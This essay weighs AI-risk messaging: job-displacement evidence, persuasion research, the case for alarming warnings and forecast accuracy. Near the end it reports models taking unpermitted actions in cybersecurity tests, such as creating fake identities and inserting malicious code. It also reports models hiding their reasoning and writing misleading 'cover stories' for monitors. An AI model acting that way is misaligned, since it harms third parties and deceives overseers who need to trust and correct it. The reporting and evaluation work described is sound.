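### The industry tests and advertises too

Supporters of AI use the same methods. In *Persuasion with Precision*, a report for the advisory firm Teneo, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) tested arguments in favour of AI on 2,004 British adults and polled 102 members of parliament. Their randomised trial gave people different arguments at random, so it could show whether an argument changed minds, which the forced choices in the Seismic survey could not. The only argument that produced a measurable shift was that AI could improve public services, with shorter waits in the National Health Service. It raised support for AI from 45% to 56%, which Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd describe as going from losing a referendum to winning one.

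Ng's complaint about groups that look for whatever will turn people against AI seems to also apply to a firm that looks for whatever will turn them in favour of it. The Teneo argument is hopeful and unlikely to frighten anyone, but the researchers chose it because it works. Voters who hear it don't learn whether waits will actually get shorter, just as those who hear "dehumanizing" don't learn anything about the mind. Bad practice by one side doesn't excuse the other, but it suggests that the problem is choosing messages only for their effect, whichever emotion they use.

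Both sides have found that modest claims work better than sweeping ones. The promise of shorter waits worked better than more dramatic visions of AI transforming society. People in the Engagious groups did not believe an optimistic script that promised miracles in health, food and the economy, just as they had not believed in catastrophe until they heard about a real incident. The script may not have been the strongest case against guardrails, since the researchers were looking for a case for them. Van Riel and colleagues surveyed technology professionals and found that fewer than 2% could pick out more than half of the arguments that the public or politicians found most compelling. The more senior professionals did worse.

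The industry also spends heavily on campaigns, through political funds and television commercials. It warns, among other things, that regulation will hold back American progress. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the insiders who blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lehane's warning about what frightened people can do may be fair, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in quieter critics.

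## The case that messages about jobs exploit anxiety about work and identity

Messages about jobs ranked first in Seismic's message test. Critics think this is because most people have pictured losing their job, while few have seriously pictured the end of humanity. A warning about displacement easily triggers that existing worry, and its sender can benefit even if the listener's job turns out to be safe.

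### Work and self-respect

People's jobs shape what they and others think they are good at. Researchers call the part of a person's self-image that rests on a trade or profession an occupational identity. Jennifer Petriglieri, who studies organisations, argued in 2011 that people feel an identity is under threat when something seems likely to harm its value, its meaning or their ability to act on it. For example, an illustrator whose clients start generating pictures with AI could keep her job but earn less from her skill, no longer be seen as talented because of it, and spend her days correcting the hands in AI-generated pictures.

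Other researchers study what happens when people feel that machines threaten human distinctiveness, the sense that people have qualities machines lack. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten reported in 2016 that people felt this threat more strongly when a robot looked more human. Americans now seem to have similar worries about thinking. In a July 2025 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Americans expected AI to change many human capacities over the coming decade, mostly for the worse. But they were judging people in general, and someone can be pessimistic about humanity and still feel secure at work.

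Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found in 2019 that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. Being replaced by a person threatened their self-worth more, because it invited comparison, while being replaced by a robot made them worry more about their economic future. So a warning about AI and jobs can raise worries about self-worth or about money, and the wording probably affects which.

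In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and that people on lower incomes were more concerned. Among students, 60% feared they would struggle to find work. In focus groups, people often talked about respect and feeling replaceable, and they described technological change as something that happens to them.

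Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people worry about dignity and personal value as well as pay. They point out that American unemployment was only 4.2% at the time, but this is weak evidence because people can fear for next year's wages even when unemployment is low. Their focus groups are better evidence, although a few conversations can't show how widespread the feeling is. They also cite a German study that followed people from 2000 to 2020 and found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being, but German workers have strong legal protections, and the study ended before ChatGPT.

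In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release for the survey, founder Sander Volten said the group had found five places where public opinion was "tinder-dry", and that one spark, such as a round of layoffs, could "set the whole thing ablaze". The metaphor is unfortunate for an organisation that wants to make people safer, and it is critics' best evidence that some campaigners see workers' anxiety as useful to their cause.

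### Half of all entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that half of entry-level office jobs might be gone within five years. This touches the anxiety of people who haven't yet started a career, and of their parents. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, mentions a *New York Times* report from the same month that the "job apocalypse" might already have reached recent graduates, and a Senate committee's warning in October 2025 that AI could threaten about 100 million American jobs in a decade.

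Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI can do office work. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, which values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. Scherer infers that Anthropic thinks its technology could perform virtually all of that work, though the quoted passage is milder and refers to making those workers "meaningfully more productive". Either way, a company with nearly $1 trillion in future spending commitments needs a very large market, and a forecast that AI will do the work of half of all junior office staff implies one.

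Large numbers like these are easy to confuse with measures of exposure. An occupation is exposed to AI if the technology could do many of its tasks or speed them up. King's College London cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 70% of British workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. A careless headline writer could report this as 70% of jobs at risk, but the figure also includes workers who would only finish their paperwork faster.

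The best evidence that exposure to AI has begun to affect young people's employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers in more and less exposed occupations. After adjusting for shocks that affected a whole firm, they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. Experienced workers' employment remained stable.

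Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study in August with data through June. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of young workers in exposed occupations was now 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. In simplified form,

gap = 1 − (exposed employment ÷ less exposed employment),

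where both start at 100. Suppose employment of young people in less exposed jobs rises to 120 while employment in exposed jobs slips to 97.2. The gap is then 19%, although exposed employment has fallen by less than 3%. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, warns readers against concluding that AI has cost 19% of young people their jobs. On the same measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025.

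The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human work, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. One would expect this pattern if AI were a cause.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) object to the timing. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, then declined sharply. They think employment fell later simply because firms had stopped replacing people who left. This would show up quickly in a study of 22- to 25-year-olds, because that age group depends heavily on new hiring.

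This is a good objection to the early results, but a brief freeze in 2022 can't easily explain a gap that was still widening in 2026. Everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was between 17 and 21 when vacancies peaked, so few would have been looking for a graduate job. Something must have kept hiring low since then. High interest rates are one candidate, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap persists after they adjust for rates. They also advise caution because the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

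Researchers at US regional Federal Reserve banks also find a change in hiring, but disagree about the details. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Cleveland Fed, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young, because people in those occupations take longer to find new jobs. In January, economists at the Dallas Fed had traced lower youth employment mainly to fewer people, such as students, moving straight into work from outside the labour force. Neither found layoffs to be the main cause.

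One prominent warning about jobs has already proved wrong. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that this year's American graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that their unemployment in June, July and August did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

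Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't get a job in software may take one in a shop and then count as employed. Unemployment figures also wouldn't measure the harm to that person's occupational identity. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to call it right or wrong. Employment of young people in exposed jobs has fallen, as he predicted, but by far less than half.

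### Layoffs credited to AI

Some employers attribute job cuts to AI. Critics call this "AI washing" when the company would have made the cuts anyway. Executives can sound forward-looking by citing AI instead of admitting to weak sales or overhiring, which would make them look like bad managers. Pressure to use AI adds to the temptation, as 64% of British employers told King's College London that investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use it. The remaining workers also hear this message and may be less likely to ask for a raise if they think software could replace them.

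Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) counts 75,321 job cuts announced by American employers in November, 71% more than in October. Employers attributed 28% of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data, puts the cuts attributed to AI at 20,992 in November, over sixteen times the October number, and at 142,393 for the year so far.

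Layoff announcements vary widely from month to month because a few large companies can dominate the total, so a sixteenfold jump in one month does not mean that AI became sixteen times better at office work. Some of the announced plans also take years. For example, Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced job cuts of all kinds were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and unemployment was 4.1% in October. Someone who read only about the AI layoffs would probably guess that both numbers were worse.

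Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a useful test from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the data company Lightcast, which say a plan that cites AI must name the work AI changes. For example, an insurer would pass if it said software now reads routine claims, but not if it said only that it was reorganising for the age of AI.

Even a specific claim can be premature. Klarna, a payments company, announced with much publicity that AI would replace 700 customer-service workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was again trying human staff for this work, and admitted it had given too much weight to cost.

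Some of the cuts are probably real displacement. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes a Goldman Sachs strategist, Sarah Dong, who says AI's effects on the labour market have become "increasingly visible in recent months". The bank's research in August had found them limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins is sceptical because there is little evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive, and cites a report that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. But busy people may be more likely to try AI. A company can also cut staff because it expects AI to do their work, then find that AI can't, and those workers have still lost their jobs.

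Studies of the whole workforce find little sign of mass layoffs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, compared occupations with different levels of exposure to AI as its use spread. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings or on the rate at which people lost work, and say their estimates are precise enough to rule out anything close to large-scale displacement.

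Workers' own reports are consistent with this. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. But people often don't know why they lost a job, and someone who would have applied for a job that was never advertised can't report having lost it.

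### The office jobs that never appeared

Those missing jobs would show up in total employment. In a November report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

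The number depends on the trend line. Growth might have slowed without AI, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) reach a similar view in *Aggregate or Structural?*, written for the Richmond Fed. Since mid-2023, the chance of finding a job has fallen most for people with steady work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI, but less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall. AI can't be the whole explanation if people whose work it barely affects are also struggling to find jobs.

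The evidence supports a fairly modest warning that some kinds of office work have become harder to enter, and that AI is probably one reason. It doesn't support telling a 50-year-old accountant that AI is about to take her job. Popular messages rarely make that distinction, and people who want a large audience have little reason to make it.

### "Stop Hiring Humans" and other sales pitches

In late 2024 Artisan, a startup that sells AI sales agents, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". It also advertised that its AI workers wouldn't complain about work-life balance. The ads were aimed at managers but mostly annoyed other people, and that reaction brought the company far more attention than the ads would have brought alone. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, later said he didn't want people to stop hiring humans, and the company was recruiting at the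 time.

Labour statistics can't refute the slogan, because its own author doesn't believe it. The complaint is that it is disrespectful, since it presents people's need for rest as a product defect. Anyone in the focus groups who already felt replaceable would have recognised the tone.

A more polite pitch tells workers to adopt AI or lose out to those who do. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI, said in 2025 that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself. Chip makers, software companies and people who sell courses all gain if workers believe this. The pitch touches a fear of incompetence. It also presents the rival as a person, so if Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni are right, it should hurt people's pride more than a plain warning about machines.

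The pitch has some truth to it. In Dixon's survey, about 9% of workers said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI, three times as many as had lost a job to it. But a person can learn every available tool and still work in a shrinking occupation, and the payroll data suggest that the occupation matters a great deal.

Adopting AI doesn't seem to calm people either. Hartley and colleagues asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, but it was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. People who used AI ten more hours a week gave answers 3.2 percentage points higher on average, even when compared with similar people in the same broad occupation. The most fearful users tended to give AI tasks at the core of a job, such as programming, while the less fearful were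 more likely to use it for writing.

Hartley and colleagues think people become worried as they learn from experience what AI can do, but worried people may also take up AI sooner. Estimates vary widely around the average, and 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%. The researchers say fear of losing a job to AI rivals people's total fear of losing a job, but they compare a two-year risk with a one-year risk. A 20% chance over two years is between 10% and 11% a year if the risk is steady. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. Fear of AI is still strikingly high, since it would account for most of that total.

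### Worry for the country and worry for oneself

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) compared the views of 2,000 members of the British public with those of 506 senior business decision-makers. The two groups agreed about Amodei's forecast but disagreed about most other things.

| Belief | Public | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 37% |
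| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17% | 49% |
| New jobs will make up for those lost | 28% | 66% |
| AI will replace over a quarter of entry-level roles within three years | 44% | 26% (own organisation) |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years (at least fairly likely) | 56% | 59% |
| Companies will spend the savings on more AI, with further job losses | 59% | 51% |

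Most employers thought it likely that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear, but only about one in four expected to replace even a quarter of their own. The two predictions cover periods that differ by two years, which explains some of the gap. Many employers probably also think the losses will happen mainly at other companies.

Workers show the same pattern. Of those surveyed, 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but only 38% worried about their own job. These answers are compatible, since someone with a safe job can still fear a recession or have a daughter looking for work. But people generally know much more about their own job than about the national economy, which they have to learn about from headlines and forecasts. An alarming message can therefore change their view of the economy more easily than their view of their own job.

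Most workers (55%) were not worried about AI taking their job, which fits poorly with the claim that displacement messages make workers in general fear for their own worth. The claim fits graduates better. They were more worried about their own jobs than non-graduates were (45% to 34%), and their occupational identity often rests on the kind of thinking that AI companies say they can automate. People also seem to protect their sense of competence, since 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think but only 27% said it had harmed their own.

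Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of the jobs, whereas the researchers asked whether it will. He has since become more optimistic, but that correction is much less memorable than his first statement. Young people may already be basing choices partly on such forecasts. Given the growth of AI, 30% of university students would choose a different subject and 12% would not go to university at all. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it.

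### Telling workers about the risk

Randomised experiments can show how a warning affects people, whereas surveys can't, because people who worry may also seek out warnings. In an experiment reported in 2023, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner told some workers how easily machines could automate their occupations. Workers had, on average, underestimated this risk. Those who learned the true figure became more concerned about their professional future and more willing to take further training. In the most automatable occupations, willingness rose by about five percentage points.

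That is a good result for people who want to warn workers. The participants felt worse, but they had been too optimistic, and the information gave them a reason to act. Unlike most public warnings, however, the messages concerned each person's own occupation. A trainee solicitor can't learn from a claim about half of all entry-level office jobs whether to retrain, or as what. It is also easier to say in a survey that you are willing to train than to do it.

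Political views seem harder to change. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, ran three experiments with American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). The information they received convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang's work predates ChatGPT, and people may react differently to a technology they use every day. Still, Zhang's findings fit what Seismic heard in its focus groups, where people tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

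If both experiments are right, warnings about jobs are better at sending people to a course than at winning them a law. Sellers of courses gain from that, while campaigners who hope to turn anxiety into votes may be disappointed. Fear can also change what people do with their money. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that workers who expect a layoff spend differently before any layoff happens. A false alarm therefore has a cost even if everyone keeps their job. (Some psychiatrists have proposed a clinical name for the distress, which belongs with the evidence on well-being.)

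### The reply that early warning helps

Defenders of displacement messages say that workers and governments need time, because retraining can take years, and so can setting up a scheme to pay for it. Waiting until job losses are obvious in national statistics would be too late for the first people affected. Irwin and Brown mention one proposal that needs an early start, from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents. He wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, rather than rely on cash payments to people who have lost work.

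The recent evidence strengthens this argument. Reduced hiring is less visible than a factory closure. A firm that hires three graduates instead of five doesn't announce it, and the two who miss out may conclude that they weren't good enough. An accurate warning could be a relief to them, since it offers an explanation that isn't about their ability. Critics who say that messages about jobs hurt people's self-respect tend to overlook this.

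Reassurance can mislead too. The World Economic Forum forecast in 2025 that about 90 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 while 170 million new ones appeared. King's College London presented these totals to survey respondents as effects of AI, but they cover every major trend the Forum studied, including the green transition and changes in population. Even if the forecast is correct, the new jobs may be in other countries or need other skills, so a redundant copywriter can learn very little from it about their own prospects. "No widespread displacement" is accurate, but a school-leaver could take it to mean that nothing has changed. Employers who reassure their staff may have doubts themselves, since 51% of employers in the King's College London survey expected companies to put the savings from AI into more AI and cause further job losses.

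Both sides also tend to underestimate what people already understand. In the same survey, 48% of the British public correctly said entry-level vacancies had fallen since 2022, and only 10% named AI as the main reason. The most common answer was a combination of causes, which is close to what the economists say. University students were less informed, although they have the most at stake. They were twice as likely as the public to think vacancies had risen, and nearly twice as likely to blame AI for the fall.

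## The case for alarming messages

People who warn that AI could kill everyone often agree that some warnings are profitable and that some frighten people who can't do anything about the danger. They warn anyway because they think it is real. MIRI defended this approach with unusual candor in its May 2024 communications strategy. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it says of its tone, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it."

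### A duty to warn

An engineer who thinks a bridge is about to collapse should tell the people walking towards it, even if the news upsets them and the engineer is only fairly sure. MIRI applies the same reasoning to AI. It thinks lawmakers will act strongly enough only if they understand that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". It also asks insiders who have discussed the risk only with each other for years to raise it with friends and family.

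The case for alarming messages is stronger because most of the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it, and they can't object to a risk they haven't heard about. Jacob Coxon accused his former employers of gambling with other people's lives. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Sun, a journalist, says the public is right to think that some people in Silicon Valley are gambling with everyone's future.

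How much the duty to warn requires depends on how good the warner's grounds are. An engineer who has measured the cracks in a bridge can say more than one who has a bad feeling about it, and each should say what the warning is based on. People who hear warnings about AI also have fewer options than people warned about a bridge, who can take another route. MIRI responds that governments do have options, which is why it mainly addresses them.

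MIRI gives a strategic reason as well as a moral one. It says only "the full unvarnished message" will motivate the action it wants. That is a claim about persuasion, and research could prove it wrong. Even then, the duty to warn would remain. MIRI also seems prepared to accept the consequences of candour, since it expects some people to discount its views or stop inviting it to meetings for a while.

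### When softened language misleads

MIRI says that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but give a milder version in public. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and tells a parliamentary committee that AI "raises important safety questions". The statement is true, but the committee will assume that anyone who thought the chance was that high would have said so, and will conclude that the risk is much lower.

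Something similar happens with jobs. Sun interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all had no idea. Many added that it was a scary time and that they expected few jobs to be left for that teenager. Sun chose the researchers informally, so her interviews can't show how common this view is, but a teenager who heard only the companies' advertisements wouldn't know that anyone there held it.

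The defenders' best argument is probably that people should say how dangerous they believe AI is, but this also counts against exaggeration. MIRI thinks extinction is the expected outcome, so its bluntest wording matches its belief. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade. If his estimate is anywhere near 10%, he would mislead people by saying that AI will kill us all, just as he would by saying only that it raises important questions.

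Even MIRI simplifies for a mass audience. It planned a short, powerful book for general readers and a separate online reference for the "nuance and complexity" the book would have to leave out. The book was published as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and far more people have seen that title than will ever consult a reference.

### Public attention and democratic control

Elected politicians want to please their constituents, so MIRI reasons that regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that the business and technology worlds were obsessed with the latest warnings, while the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". In September, senators on both sides responded to Coxon's posts within days.

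Sun noticed a change even earlier. Between her trips to Washington in February and March, she says, policymakers went from dismissing AI models as "stochastic parrots" (systems that merely recombine text they have seen) to urgently seeking a response because their constituents were worried. But many of them were worried about data centres, jobs and children. The policymakers' response shows that public pressure works, but not that warnings about extinction created it.

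Attention can also grow without anyone learning anything. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

Defenders can accept this and say that public attention only has to get the subject onto the agenda, so that experts and hearings can examine it. That works better if good proposals are ready. Sun reports that politicians looking for ideas about AI far outnumber the compelling ideas, so a frightened legislature might pass whatever bill a company has already drafted. Alongside its demand for a shutdown, MIRI has one modest proposal, which asks governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements,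 controls on computing power and procedures they would need to halt dangerous development quickly. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still support that.

People also need a way to act on what they hear. Sun points out that unions gave factory workers a way to negotiate over automation in the twentieth century, while most office workers have nothing comparable. She thinks this is partly why people express anger about AI by booing at graduations, protesting against data centres and occasionally resorting to violence. A campaign that raises alarm without offering people a useful way to respond could lead to more of these reactions and no new law.

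### Warnings that cost the sender something

Defenders also dispute the charge that warnings are advertising, arguing that a warning that ends someone's career or invites regulation is an unlikely way to sell a product. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic about ten weeks before the company went public.

A profitable warning is weak evidence of danger because companies might issue it either way. A costly one should be stronger evidence, but less so than it first appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher who believes in the danger resigns and warns the public with probability 3%, while one who doesn't believe in it does so with probability 0.1%. The warning is thirty times as likely to come from a believer, so it is probably sincere. But researchers can be wrong. Suppose that 60% would believe in the danger if it were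 real, and 30% would believe in it even if it weren't. Then

P(warning if there is danger) = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0184

P(warning if there is none) = 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0097

A reader who thought the chance of serious danger was 5% should now think it is about 9%. The sacrifice required to give the warning filters out people who don't mean what they say, but not those who are sincerely mistaken. AI companies also employ thousands of people, so a few might resign in alarm even if hardly any of their colleagues agreed.

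Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of Coxon's posts the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". Türk isn't an AI researcher and may have been relying on what the companies had disclosed, so his call adds little technical evidence. Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of AI who signed the 2023 extinction statement, is a better witness because he can judge the technical claims himself.

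Other warnings came before there were large profits to protect. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review that is very critical of such warnings, note that Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. This was eight years before ChatGPT, so he can't have been advertising chatbots. However, he helped to found OpenAI the following year, partly because of such fears, and a sincere early warning can still help to raise money later.

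The advertising charge is most convincing when companies are recruiting or raising money. Sun, who has spent a lot of time with the people involved, says the leading AI companies have chosen "risk-heavy messaging" for the past five years to attract top talent and investors.

The evidence from the months before the companies' planned share sales is more mixed. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two, said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both companies were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing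 fast while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

Restricting a product reduces its sales, but calling it "too powerful to release" might excite investors. However, Anthropic sounded less alarmed that August as the share sales approached. If warnings were simply a way to sell shares, both companies would probably have sounded more alarmed.

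A company's actions are better evidence than its statements. In October, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of ways Anthropic's conduct fell short of its warnings, and Dario Amodei answered with a list of his own. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular, delayed the Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and put very strong biological safeguards on its models. Calvin pointed to the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that drops its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control.

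Amodei says the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated the call to pace AI development. He defends the revised policy as necessary flexibility and argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. Mowshowitz thinks the items on Amodei's list did cost the company a lot, but that other considerations compelled it to act in several cases.

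A company that believes its own warnings might buy $500 billion of computing power if it also believes that worse people would otherwise win. But the purchase means Anthropic isn't giving up its business to make its point, whereas Coxon gave up his job. Advertising may partly explain why companies issue warnings, but it explains very little about the warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Türk or the people who resign.

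### Forecasts that were too slow

A duty to warn depends on the danger being real, and defenders say events have made this one harder to dismiss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

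Todd includes his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters expected less, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

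Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and only slightly. Todd says that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. This weakens the criticism that executives exaggerate what AI can do. The best-known alarming forecast, *AI 2027*, was also fairly close. It is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%.

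But these forecasts were mostly about abilities, and the danger also depends on what happens next. One way to separate the questions is

P(extinction) = P(AI far surpasses people) × P(people lose control of it, if so) × P(everyone dies, if they do)

Suppose two people both put the chance of AI far surpassing people at 80%, and the chance of then losing control at 50%. If one thinks a loss of control has a 25% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 2%, their estimates of extinction are 10% and 0.8%. Todd's scores are good evidence that AI may far surpass people soon, but they don't show which estimate is right. He also notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. AI's abilities can improve much faster than the world changes.

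### How dangerous the models are now

The evidence about control is thinner but still worrying. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 actions that models took without permission during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's Samuel Marks said researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

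By November the concern was about models the public hadn't seen. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

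This testimony is serious, but outsiders can't check most of it. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The sources also disagree. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models altogether. The researcher's remark about trickery is partly a forecast, because the internal models do not yet surpass people in nearly all fields.

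In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic's assessment more closely than most outsiders. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that "low" was probably correct for the models of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

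Critics can cite this review because outside experts judged the risk from models at the time to be low, which doesn't fit a message that catastrophe is imminent. Defenders can reply that limited ability protects people only until models improve, and that models have improved faster than almost anyone expected. The critics' reading is better for the models the review covered, but the defenders' seems better for the next few years. The review was also fairly lightweight, since METR's researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

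METR had much more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

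Nobody yet knows how to properly measure the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) takes that risk seriously but calls the science of it "nascent", "to put it generously". Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A good score is therefore weak reassurance, and anyone who warns of extinction with a precise probability has no established method for calculating it.

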